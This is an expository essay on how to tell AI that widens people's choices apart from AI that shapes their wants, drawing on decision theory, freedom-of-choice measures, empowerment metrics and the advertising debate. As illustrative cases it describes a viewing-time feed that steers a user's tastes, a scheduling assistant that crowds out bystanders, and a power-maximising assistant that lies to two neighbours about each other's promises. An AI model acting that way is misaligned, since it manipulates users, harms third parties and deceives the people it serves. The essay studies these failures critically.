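# Telling AI that widens people's choices apart from AI that shapes what they want

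## Options, beliefs and preferences

Technology can change what people do by changing what they are able to do or what they want. A bridge lets people cross a river they already wanted to cross, while a cigarette advertisement works at least partly by making people want to smoke. Two widespread kinds of artificial intelligence can give people new options and change their tastes or aims at the same time. Recommender systems select and rank items, such as posts, films or products, for each user. Assistants are conversational AI systems that answer, advise and act for a user. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several tests for telling the two effects apart, and they disagree about which changes in what people want are acceptable.

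Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to. A person's option set is everything they could do or get in a given situation. Much of it may be of no use to them, like a grant they have never heard of or a lawsuit that would cost more than they own. An effective option is one the person knows of, understands and can afford to take. Followers of the capability approach, a framework for judging what people are really able to do and be, similarly distinguish real freedoms from merely formal rights. They use "conversion factors" to mean the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn a resource into an achievement. For example, a bicycle is of little use to someone who cannot ride or who lives where there are no roads.

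A belief is a view about how the world is. A preference is a disposition to rank one outcome above another, whether it is a passing want or a settled value. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), stress that preferences are subjective (they belong to someone) and comparative (they set one thing against another). Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, meaning that a belief ought to change when it fails to match the world, whereas a desire moves its owner to change the world. A tradition going back to David Hume concludes that reason can fault a preference only if it rests on a false belief or clashes with other preferences. On that view, it is hard to criticize an AI system for giving people the *wrong* wants, so we have to look at how it gave them.

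### One evening, four explanations

Suppose that Ruth spends her Thursday evenings at home with a film. One Thursday she goes to a choir rehearsal across town instead. Why?

Ruth may have a new option because the city has started running a late bus, and until now she had no way of getting home from the choir. Or she may have new information. Perhaps the bus always ran, but she thought the choir held auditions until a friend told her that it takes beginners. This information also turns an option she merely had into an effective one. Or perhaps she knew all this, and only the choice architecture has changed, meaning the way options are arranged and presented, including their order, wording and defaults. For example, the events page on her phone used to list films first and now lists the choir first. Or perhaps none of these things has changed, and Ruth has come to care more for singing than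 for films.

An observer who sees only where Ruth goes on Thursday cannot tell these stories apart. The observer would need to know what happens when the change is undone. If the bus is cancelled, the Ruth of the first story stays at home wishing she could go. If the films return to the top of the page, the Ruth of the third story probably goes back to watching them. The Ruth of the last story would still pick the choir with the old list, buses and information. She has had a preference shift, which is a change in ranking that outlasts the moment of choice and that neither new information nor new options explain.

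New information and a changed preference can produce the same behaviour. In the standard model, the value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a film is worth 5 to Ruth, a choir rehearsal where she fits in is worth 10, and one where she does not is worth 0. If she puts her chance of fitting in at 0.4, the rehearsal is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she stays at home. Her friend's news changes her beliefs, raising the chance to 0.8, so the rehearsal is now worth 8 and she goes. She would also go if her beliefs stayed the same but her values changed so that a good rehearsal was worth 15 to her, since 0.4 × 15 = 6.

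Some economists have doubted that the second case ever occurs. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, given changes in prices and information. On their view, a person who stops wearing last year's coat wanted social distinction all along, and the coat no longer provides it. If this were true of all behaviour, no technology would shape people's underlying preferences. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give several reasons to think that preferences do change. Habit, imitation and parental influence have worked well as explanations of behaviour, tastes vary with hormones and age, and most people can remember wanting things that no longer interest them. Self-restraint is also hard to explain unless tastes can change. Stigler and Becker's method is still a useful check against concluding too quickly that someone's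 preferences have changed (Ruth may only ever have wanted company). But applying it everywhere requires inventing a hidden constant desire for each visible change, and at some point it is simpler to accept that preferences change.

News can change a person's preferences without giving them any reason for the change. If Ruth learns that her brother has died and loses her taste for company, the news caused the change, but she learned nothing from it about what company is like, so this counts as a preference shift. New information rules out a preference shift only when it bears on how well an option serves what the person already wanted.

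The difficulty of reading preferences off behaviour is a practical one for AI, because most systems learn about their users by watching them choose. Economists speak of "revealed" preferences, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual way of inferring them. It assumes that people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

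The probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility E[U(c)], and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better by their own standards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Flipping the sign of both β and U leaves their product, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged, but the formula then describes someone who reliably picks what is worse by their own standards. Nobody believes that about Ruth, but her choices alone do not rule it out. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that observation cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality without some assumptions about what it would be rational to want or do.

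Asking people what they prefer also has a problem, which is that their answers can depend on how the question is worded. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) recall the classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate and turned against it when they heard the matching death rate. People seem to form some of the preferences they report only when they are asked.

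### Wants, goals and values

A person can have several kinds of preferences at once, and they can conflict. At seven o'clock on a wet Thursday, Ruth wants to stay on the sofa. She also has a goal of singing in the spring concert, and she values friendship, which the choir supports. Kanwal and Tran separate four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values. The layers change at different speeds. People give extra weight to immediate comfort, so Ruth may sincerely plan on Monday to go out on Thursday, then prefer the sofa when Thursday comes, though she has learned nothing in between.

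Ruth may also have a view about which of her conflicting preferences should win. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, think any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences, but they add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. The layers matter because a system can serve one at the expense of another. Software that always helped Ruth do what she felt like at seven o'clock would satisfy her preference at that moment each week, but it might go against her meta-preference.

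### How preferences change

Many changes in preference come from learning. Someone who hears that fluoride prevents tooth decay begins to prefer fluoride toothpaste, and will drop that preference if the claim turns out to be false, but their wish for healthy teeth stays the same. Learning by doing can change underlying preferences too. In experiments that Kanwal and Tran review, people who had picked one of two items came to value it more and the rejected one less, most often when their first preference had been weak or uncertain. Franklin and colleagues accordingly treat behaviour and preference as causes of each other. The four explanations of Ruth's evening can therefore apply one after another. The order of a list might get her to a first rehearsal, and by the tenth she would go whatever the list looked like.

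People also change their minds by reflecting, for instance when they notice that two of their preferences conflict. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose answers to moral questions vary over time, and separates "legitimate" changes from those an AI system might do better to ignore. Some participants may have been working out what they preferred while they decided, and it would be odd to treat that as an error in the data.

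Others set out to change their own tastes, for example by learning to like running or training themselves out of a craving. The philosopher Elijah Millgram has doubted that this can produce genuine desires. He imagines a car salesman who makes himself love useless accessories in order to sell them. When the salesman loses his job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers where the taste came from and does not act on it. But many runners remember that they once had to force themselves, and they still like running. The example seems to show only that a taste adopted purely for work need not outlast the job.

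People may adapt their preferences to the options they have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) defines adaptive preference formation as the unconscious altering of preferences in light of the options available, and contrasts it with "character planning", in which a person knowingly fits their aims to their limits. The two look similar from the outside because both start with an unavailable option and end with a person content to go without it.

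Preferences also drift without anyone intending it. Adolescents care a great deal about novelty and their peers' approval, while older people care more about close relationships, and whole generations differ according to the conditions they grew up in. Hunger changes what people want too, but only until they eat, so it doesn't count as a preference shift. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's historical preferences will serve them worse and worse as their circumstances change.

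Finally, other people and their products influence what a person wants. Parents, friends, advertisers and recommender systems usually do this through the processes above. For example, an advertiser may supply facts, and a feed may build a habit. Schools influence preferences on purpose, and few people object when a school tries to make children care about fairness. Outside influence therefore cannot be enough to make a preference unacceptable, because almost every preference would then be unacceptable.

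### Freedom and autonomy

Philosophers distinguish the question of what a person can do from the question of whether their desires are their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a driver who turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. Nobody forces the driver to take this route or blocks the other roads. But the driver is a smoker desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes. They know the detour will probably make them miss a train to an important appointment, and they long to be rid of the craving, so there is an obvious sense in which they are not in charge.

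Freedom, in the sense that matters for counting options, concerns what a person is able to do. Writers disagree about what can make a person unfree to do something. Hillel Steiner held that only physical impossibility can. G. A. Cohen held that lack of money can too, since someone will stop a person who tries to take a jacket from a shop without paying. The notion of an effective option is broader still, because it includes ignorance as an obstacle as well as lack of money. Most writers on freedom in this sense agree that it should not depend on what the person wants, since otherwise a slave could become free by ceasing to want anything the master forbids.

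According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move someone to act. Theories differ over whether a desire's authenticity depends on the person's approval of it or on its history. A person can also lack autonomy in only one part of life. An addicted smoker, for example, may govern themselves well in everything except smoking. Autonomy is also distinct from having options. A prisoner can have fully independent desires and no way to act on them, while someone with many options may be choosing the one that somebody else has taught them to want.

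### Two kinds of system and four cases

Engineers build a recommender by fitting a model to records of what users have clicked, watched or bought, often filling gaps with the behaviour of similar users. The software then ranks items by the response it predicts. In the commercial systems that Franklin and colleagues described in 2022, that response was a click, a purchase or more time on the platform. An assistant starts as a language model, a program that predicts text. Its developers commonly collect people's judgements about which answers are better, fit a reward function to those judgements, and train the model to produce answers that score highly on it. High scores in both systems reflect what people clicked on or approved of, but don't show how they came to want it.

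Four cases will serve to try out the proposed tests.

The first is a translation app. A woman who has moved abroad points her phone at a letter from the tax office and reads it in her own language. She can now answer the letter, argue with her landlord and follow the local news. After a year, she may also be less interested in learning the local language than she would have been without the app.

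In the second case, an employer enrols every new worker in a pension plan and pays part of each worker's wages into it. Anyone can leave by filling in a short form. The default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing, is to save. Under the old scheme, workers had to fill in a similar form to join. Apart from which choice requires the form, workers have the same options under both schemes, but many who would never have joined now stay in.

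The third is a video feed whose makers train it to maximise viewing time. A man opens it to find out how to repair a tap. The software picks each video by predicting how long he will watch, and it draws on an enormous catalogue, most of which he could never have found unaided. Some months later he spends two hours a night on videos about a subject that used to bore him, and he says he enjoys them.

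In the last case, a nurse asks an assistant whether to leave her job. The reply might mention a training grant she did not know about, list the risks of leaving before the benefits, or ask what she wants from work and suggest that security matters less than she thinks. Any of these might lead her to resign, and because one answer can contain all of them, even she may find it hard to tell which one influenced her.

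Most people would presumably say that the app widens choice and that the feed has shaped what the man wants. People disagree about the pension plan, and the answer for the assistant depends on details that the people involved may not know. A test that rules out every lasting change in taste would rule out the feed, but also the app and most good teachers. One that allows anything that adds options would allow the feed because its catalogue is large. We need a test that sorts these cases correctly and for the right reason, since one that gets all four right by luck can't be relied on for other cases.

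## How to measure whether someone has more choice

If a test allowed any influence that gave people more options, it would need a way to tell when someone has more. This is sometimes easy. When the city adds a late bus and changes nothing else, Ruth has at least as much choice as before. But most changes also take something away. If the city replaces two bus routes with a tram, neither the old set of options nor the new one contains the other, so comparing them requires a measure.

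### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu proposed three conditions for ranking option sets. A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same.

- *No choice:* {x} ~ {y}. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is, so all one-option sets are equal.
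- *Expansion:* {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more choice than one of them alone.
- *Independence:* if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same option to both sets leaves their order as it was.

A ranking is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. Only one transitive ranking meets all three conditions, even though each condition looks harmless. It is based only on the number of options, so A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

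To see why, compare {a, b} with {c, d}. The no-choice condition makes {a} and {c} equal, so adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. It also makes {b} and {d} equal, so adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}, although the sets share no options and we know nothing about what the options are. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) extends the argument one option at a time to sets of any equal size. Larger sets rank higher because of the expansion condition. It gives {a, b} ≻ {a}, and adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. Since {a, c} is equal to every other pair, {a, b, c} ranks above every pair.

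Suppose one village has a blue bus and a red bus running the same route at the same times, while another has a train and a bicycle for everyone. Each village has two options, so the count ranks them as equal, but people in the second plainly have more choice. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Pattanaik and Xu saw this problem themselves, regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, and blamed the independence condition. Independence requires that if two people have equal choice, they still do after each gains the same new option. But a red car adds a lot to the choices of someone who has only a train, and very little to those of someone who already has a blue car.

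Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice condition, under which any two situations with only one option offer equal freedom. He imagined two situations, one where he could get home from the office only by hopping on one leg and one where he could only walk normally. He thought it absurd to call these equally free when he would much rather walk. Another difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as one option, such as whether a bus with forty seats is one way to travel or forty.

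### Diversity, reasonable preferences and flexibility

One way to improve on counting options is to consider how varied they are. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares sets of options by the range they span. By this measure, people who may voice only the two most extreme political opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also voice everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that the extremes matter most for free speech. Van Hees replies that a country that banned only extreme right-wing opinions would then have less freedom of speech than one that permitted only the two extremes.

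Pattanaik and Xu later tried sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. That handles the two buses, but it counts a blue train and a red bus as offering the same variety as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Degrees of difference could separate these cases, since a new option would add more to a set the more it differs from what is already there, but Van Hees found that several ways of measuring variety like this lead to contradictions. For example, suppose holidays in Greece can last one, two, three or four weeks, and a new holiday adds more variety the further its length is from the nearest one already available. The sets {1} and {4} start out equal. If the three-week holiday is added to both, {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}, because three weeks is two weeks from the first holiday and only one from the second. Adding the two-week holiday next keeps that order, with {1, 2,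 3} above {2, 3, 4}, because it is one week from its nearest neighbour in either set. But if the two-week holiday is added before the three-week one, {2, 3, 4} ranks above {1, 2, 3}.

Ian Carter has argued that the diversity of a person's options doesn't affect how free they are. Carter (2004) distinguishes freedom from freedom of choice, and suggests that this distinction may help resolve disputes about similar options and the role of preferences.

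Another repair, proposed by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden in 1982, counts only significant options, meaning those that some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one makes no difference. This fits Sen's example but contradicts the no-choice condition. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. Under the no-choice condition, {hop} offers as much freedom as {walk}. Adding hopping to {walk} makes no difference, so {walk} offers as much freedom as {walk, hop}. These three comparisons imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself.

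Dropping the no-choice condition avoids this contradiction but leaves other difficulties. To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, pool them, keep the options that matter in the pool, and ask which set contributes more of them. If every option always matters, this is the same as the bare count. If not, the ranking can be circular. Suppose every reasonable person would take a good car over any of three worse ones, but some prefer a train or a bicycle to any car. The three worse cars rank above the train and the bicycle, with three options that matter against two. The train and the bicycle rank above the good car, two against one. But the good car ranks above the three worse cars, one against zero, because nobody wants them when the good car is available.

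It is also unclear who counts as reasonable. Jones and Sugden take the list of reasonable preferences as given, and the chooser's own preferences might not be on it. A man who loves a hobby that everyone else finds pointless would then, by their measure, gain no freedom when a club for it opened next door.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts from the chooser's own uncertainty. People often keep options open because they don't know what they will want later. If s stands for a way their preferences might turn out, p(s) for its probability and u(x, s) for the value of option x in that case, a set A is worth

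V(A) = Σ p(s) · max u(x, s)

where the maximum is over the options x in A. Suppose that Ruth decides on Monday whether to commit to a film on Thursday, commit to the choir or leave both open. She thinks she is equally likely to be tired or rested. If tired, she will value the film at 8 and the choir at 2, and if rested, the film at 4 and the choir at 10. Committing to the film is worth (8 + 4)/2 = 6, and committing to the choir is worth (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Leaving both open is worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9, since she can pick the better one on the day. An option that she would not pick in either mood adds nothing, and nor do a hundred films that she would like exactly as much as the first. Kreps proved that if someone never ranks a set below one of its own subsets, and meets one further consistency condition, their ranking can always take this form.

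Both fixes bring preferences back into the measure. Jones and Sugden's version depends on what reasonable people might want, and Kreps's depends on what Ruth might want on Thursday. This makes the measures more sensible, but less useful for distinguishing a change in someone's options from a change in their preferences.

### Empowerment

Computer scientists have a measure that ignores what people want. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 by treating a person's actions as signals sent into the world and the states that follow as the signals received. Empowerment is the channel capacity between them, meaning the most information that the actions could carry into later states:

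E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state afterwards, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which is how many bits an observer would learn about the action from seeing the state. The maximum is over all probability distributions the person could have over their actions, so empowerment measures the influence they could have, whatever they actually do.

In a deterministic world the formula becomes much simpler. Mutual information equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If each action leads to exactly one state, then knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the state, so H(S′|A) = 0 and only H(S′) remains. The entropy of N possible states is highest when they are equally likely, and is then log₂ N. The person can make them equally likely by picking one action for each reachable state and choosing among those N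 actions at random. Therefore

E = log₂ N

A person in a lift that serves four floors has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With eight floors, it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Empowerment ranks deterministic situations in the same order as a count of reachable states, because the logarithm rises with the count. But each doubling adds one bit, so going from four floors to eight counts as much as going from 400 to 800. Extra buttons that lead to the same four floors add nothing. When outcomes depend partly on chance, empowerment also falls when actions have less effect. If every button sends the lift to a random floor, empowerment is zero.

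The two buses are a problem here too, because riding in a blue bus and riding in a red one are different states if the description of the world includes colour. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three moves, and empowerment is measured by counting whole histories instead of final states. In one design, the person can't reach any of the goals, but on each move they can flip one of seven useless switches or none. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. In the other design, the switches don't work, but the person can attain any one of the four goals on any one of the three moves, or do nothing throughout. That gives only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised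 this version of empowerment would choose the design in which the person can't reach any goal.

### The ability to reach many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by what a person could achieve. They start from a wide range of possible goals, each a condition that someone might want the world to be in. For each goal g they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

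I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

with ζ greater than 1. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. This is the same figure as empowerment gives for k reachable states, but useless switches no longer count unless flipping them is on the list of goals. The assistant also doesn't have to guess which goal the person actually has.

The exponent ζ makes outcomes count for more when a person can reliably bring them about. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a person choosing between two certain outcomes with a person choosing between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes in all. With ζ = 2, the first person has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The second can reach each of the four outcomes with probability ½, which gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

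The measure also allows for human error. Heitzig and Potham use the usual model of revealed preferences, with β again for how reliably people pick the better option. Each option added to a menu is one more thing to pick by mistake, and beyond a certain size the growing risk of error outweighs the extra goals. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2 that is 19, and a person choosing from a menu of that size picks what they meant to pick slightly more than half the time. On empowerment, by contrast, a longer menu always scores higher. The result shows that a measure of choice need not reward every addition, but 19 isn't a recommended length for real menus, because the model's chooser has no help finding an option, such as a search box or a waiter.

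Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect power to empowerment through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. Imagine an observer who watches what happens and tries to work out which of N separate goals the person was pursuing. If the person can reliably reach whichever goal they have, the observer can usually tell the goal from the outcome, so high power guarantees a certain amount of revelation. And because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, the observer can't learn more than those actions could convey, which is empowerment. So

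floor set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

The guarantee holds in only one direction. The useless switches give high empowerment without any revelation. Revelation without power is also possible. If a machine with two buttons gives people what they want 90% of the time and its wires are then swapped, an observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before from the outcomes, but the person never gets what they wanted. In simulations of 1,000 random environments without useless switches or swapped wires, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation only 57.8% of the time.

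This is a good reason to measure choice by what people can attain, but the result depends on the list of goals. If someone lists "arrive in a red bus" and "arrive in a blue bus" as two goals, the village with two buses gets an extra bit of power. So we still have to decide what counts as one goal, just as we had to decide what counts as one option.

### Thousands of videos

The man who opened the video feed to learn how to repair his tap got access to thousands of videos, which is a huge gain by a bare count of options. It is also a gain by the measures of diversity, since the catalogue covers everything from plumbing to opera and some reasonable person would want almost any of it. Kreps's formula counts it as a gain too, because he may want some of those videos himself one day. These measurements stay the same when he starts spending two hours a night on a subject that used to bore him,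 because the feed has removed nothing from the catalogue.

Perhaps these measures should cover only his effective options. If he can only play a video or skip it, then over ten videos there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of choices, or 10 bits of empowerment, however many videos the catalogue holds. A search box would give him more, but only for subjects he thinks of looking up. Counting only effective options therefore gives the feed less credit for its size. By this count he still has more options than before, since he did find out how to repair the tap. The count also doesn't reveal the steering, because steering changes which options people take, and all these measures count only the options they could take.

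Heitzig and Potham's measure does better than the others here because it depends on how people behave. If "watch one video and be in bed by eleven" is a possible goal, and the man now usually fails at it when he tries, his power has fallen in that respect. But the formula adds up capabilities across all goals, so his total still rises if the feed gives him a thousand new things to watch and takes away one early night.

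Using his preferences to measure his choice can make the problem worse. Suppose he used to value the best repair video at 6 and the best one on the boring subject at 2, so a catalogue with both was worth 6 to him. If the feed leads him to value the second at 9, the same catalogue is worth 9. By his current tastes, his options have improved, even though the feed added no videos and only changed what he likes.

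The other cases also show why it matters which set we measure. The training grant already existed when the assistant mentioned it to the nurse, so her option set stays the same while her effective options grow. The translation app has the same effect on a much larger scale. The two pension schemes offer the same options, so they have the same option count and the same empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's measure could differ between them, because automatic enrolment helps people who mean to save but never fill in the form, and hinders people who mean to opt out but never do.

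### When extra options help and when they hurt

Barberà and colleagues collect several reasons for valuing freedom of choice. Most obviously, it helps people get what they want, including things they don't yet know they will want. John Stuart Mill thought that choosing exercises a person's faculties, and that a society whose members choose for themselves will be more varied. Robert Nozick thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans.

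These reasons don't support every extra option. Choosing between a good apple and a rotten one takes no judgement. Sugden pointed out that even a very good option can leave less to decide. Someone with three evenly matched job offers has to think hard about what matters to them, and a fourth that is obviously better removes the need to. They are better off, but if choice is valuable because it makes people deliberate, they have lost some of that value. Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues for five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and presents them as a paradox. One is that a set of options has some of this value whenever rational people could differ over which option is best.

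Extra options can also do harm, because they take time to look through and can be tempting. A smoker who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes would rather have fewer options, a preference Kreps's theory rules out by assuming that a larger set is never worse than a smaller one inside it. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended the theory in *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* (2001) to allow for people who prefer to limit their own options in advance. Other people may also respond to what someone is able to do. Robbers have more reason to target a night cashier who can open the safe, so the cashier might reasonably ask not to have the key.

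An assistant that cared about people's long-term options would have to weigh such cases. Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant following their measure would give people the means to hurt themselves only if it thought they very probably wouldn't, because serious harm destroys later options. This seems sensible for a loaded gun. But the assistant then decides which options each person can be trusted with, whereas the smoker decides that for herself.

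### Options at someone else's expense

Giving one person more options can leave others with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times. The manager's calendar becomes more flexible, while everyone else finds it harder to meet.

Yang and colleagues studied this in simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been alongside a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. They calculated empowerment from the simulated people's actual behaviour, without taking the maximum. The bystander had less empowerment than with the reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated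 environments, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the result depended strongly on what the assistant was trained to maximise. We can infer little about real offices from these percentages, because colleagues there complain and book rooms earlier. But the assistant harmed the bystander without being trained to, because its objective left the bystander out.

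Heitzig and Potham build a concern for other people into their formula. With their parameter for inequality aversion set to 1, the power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

where the sum is over each person's power I. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and P = 0. If one of them loses their last choice and falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 2⁰ = 1 to the sum. The sum is now above 1 and P is below zero, however much power the other person gains. So nothing given to one of them can make up for taking away the other's last choice between two things. This is a moral judgement more than a discovery about power, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

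### Whether adding options makes influence acceptable

Influence can be acceptable without adding options. A doctor who persuades a patient to quit smoking, using evidence the patient had already heard and ignored, leaves the patient with the same options. A friend who hides someone's cigarettes at their request takes an option away. In both cases, whether the influence is acceptable depends on how it works and whether the person agrees to it.

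Adding options is not sufficient either. The feed adds thousands and still steers its users, and the scheduling assistant adds some for the manager by taking them from colleagues. Deception can even increase people's ability to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham note that an assistant maximising their measure might mislead people about one another when the truth would leave them all worse off. Suppose that two neighbours would each help to clear a shared path only if they expected the other to turn up. An assistant could falsely tell each of them that the other had promised to come. Both would then turn up, and clearing the path would let them go more places. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and how they are likely to behave, which in effect adds a requirement of honesty that the measure itself did not include.

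A gain in effective options still counts in a technology's favour, and a loss that nobody asked for counts against it. But people sometimes start to want something only once they can have it, so even a technology that only adds options may change what they want.

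## When new options create new wants

Few people in England longed for coffee before merchants brought it there, and nobody missed video calls in 1850. Cases like these suggest an objection to the whole distinction between widening choice and shaping preferences:

1. A new option gives people the chance to acquire a want for it.
2. If they do acquire one, the technology that supplied the option has shaped what they want.
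3. So whatever widens choice also shapes preferences, and the distinction marks nothing.

A new option gives people the chance to acquire a new want, but often they don't acquire one. When a hotel installs a fire escape, its guests gain a real option, but hardly any of them start wanting to climb down it. In other cases, the option serves a want that people already had. Ruth wanted to sing before the city ran a late bus. She now wants to catch that bus, but only as a way home, and she would forget about it if a neighbour offered her a lift. So a new option need not change what people want for its own sake. The objection has to rest on the cases where it does, as with coffee.

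### Wants that production creates

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that nobody can justify producing more goods by pointing to the wants they satisfy if producing the goods created those wants. He thought this happened when people saw what their neighbours had and wanted it too, and when companies advertised to make people want what they sold. He compared praising production for satisfying such wants to applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning.

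Suppose a household has ten wants and can satisfy seven of them. A factory opens, and its goods and advertisements give the household five new wants and satisfy all five. The household now satisfies twelve wants instead of seven, but it still has three unsatisfied wants, and it would not have missed the new goods if the factory had never opened. Galbraith concluded that we can't assume people are better off when an economy produces more. He did not object to wants for being strange or frivolous. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts every morning, Galbraith thought there would be every reason to find him shirts, but the case would be different if the man had cultivated the demons himself.

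Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed with Galbraith that most wants depend on what other people produce, but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought our innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else, including all of art. Nobody wanted to read Jane Austen before there were novels, and schools deliberately try to teach children to like literature. If Galbraith were right, literature would have little value. Learned wants can also be very strong. Galbraith held that advertisers can persuade only people far removed from physical need, but Hayek recalled Europeans who went hungry to dress respectably.

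Hayek also distinguished influencing a want from determining it. Every producer competes with others to win customers, who also pay attention to what their neighbours buy and like. He thought no single producer could determine what a particular customer would want, though he admitted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if one could.

The example of literature shows that a want isn't worth less just because the thing wanted existed first, but it doesn't answer Galbraith's point about counting. A publisher who makes people want novels and then sells them novels has benefited them only if the novels do them some further good, such as giving them enjoyment or helping them understand other people. Novels plausibly do, but a slightly different phone every year is less likely to.

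Hayek's second reply shows that "shaping a want" can have two meanings in the objection. In the weak sense, a technology shapes a want if the person would not have had that want without the technology, as with novels and coffee. In the stronger sense, someone shapes a person's want by choosing what the person will want and making them want it. Widening people's choices often shapes their wants in the weak sense, but this doesn't imply that anyone has shaped them in the stronger sense.

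Hayek thought the strong kind was rare because of how markets worked in 1961. Advertisers then typically showed everyone the same poster and learned about its effect from sales figures. A video feed selects what each viewer sees next, records how long they watch and adjusts. Friends and other apps also influence what viewers want, so the feed doesn't fully determine it, but it probably has more influence than a poster would.

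### Hair dye and ice cream

Philosophers later argued over whether advertising takes away people's control of their own desires. In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Robert Arrington (1982) defended the advertisers. He imagined seeing a television commercial for a dye that covers grey hair and suddenly wanting to look young again. The commercial caused this desire, but Arrington thought it could still be his own. He had not always liked Burgundy or Erik Satie's music, but his desires for them were his own from the moment they first struck him. On his view, a desire is not a person's own if they would rather be without it, as with a kleptomaniac who rejects the urge to steal. He thought people accepted most of the desires they got from advertising.

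Arrington also denied that advertisers usually control their customers. He defined controlling someone as intending them to act in a certain way, causing them to do it, and intending to secure every condition that the act requires. Advertisers usually leave some of those conditions to the customer, because they connect a product to a desire the customer already has, such as for youth or adventure. In a note, he conceded that advertisers who intentionally moulded people's basic desires would be controlling them.

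Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, replied that Arrington's standards were too low. In one of his examples, a shopper reads about a sale and buys a jacket for its colour and style. In another, a cinema flashes ice cream advertisements too briefly for the audience to notice, and people buy ice cream in the interval. (The cinema story was famous, but nobody has replicated the result and the study seems to have been a hoax.) The shopper has judged the jacket, whereas the cinema has bypassed its customers' judgment, and they would probably resent this if they found out. Crisp thought that advertisements linking products to unconscious desires for power or sex were wrong for the same reason.

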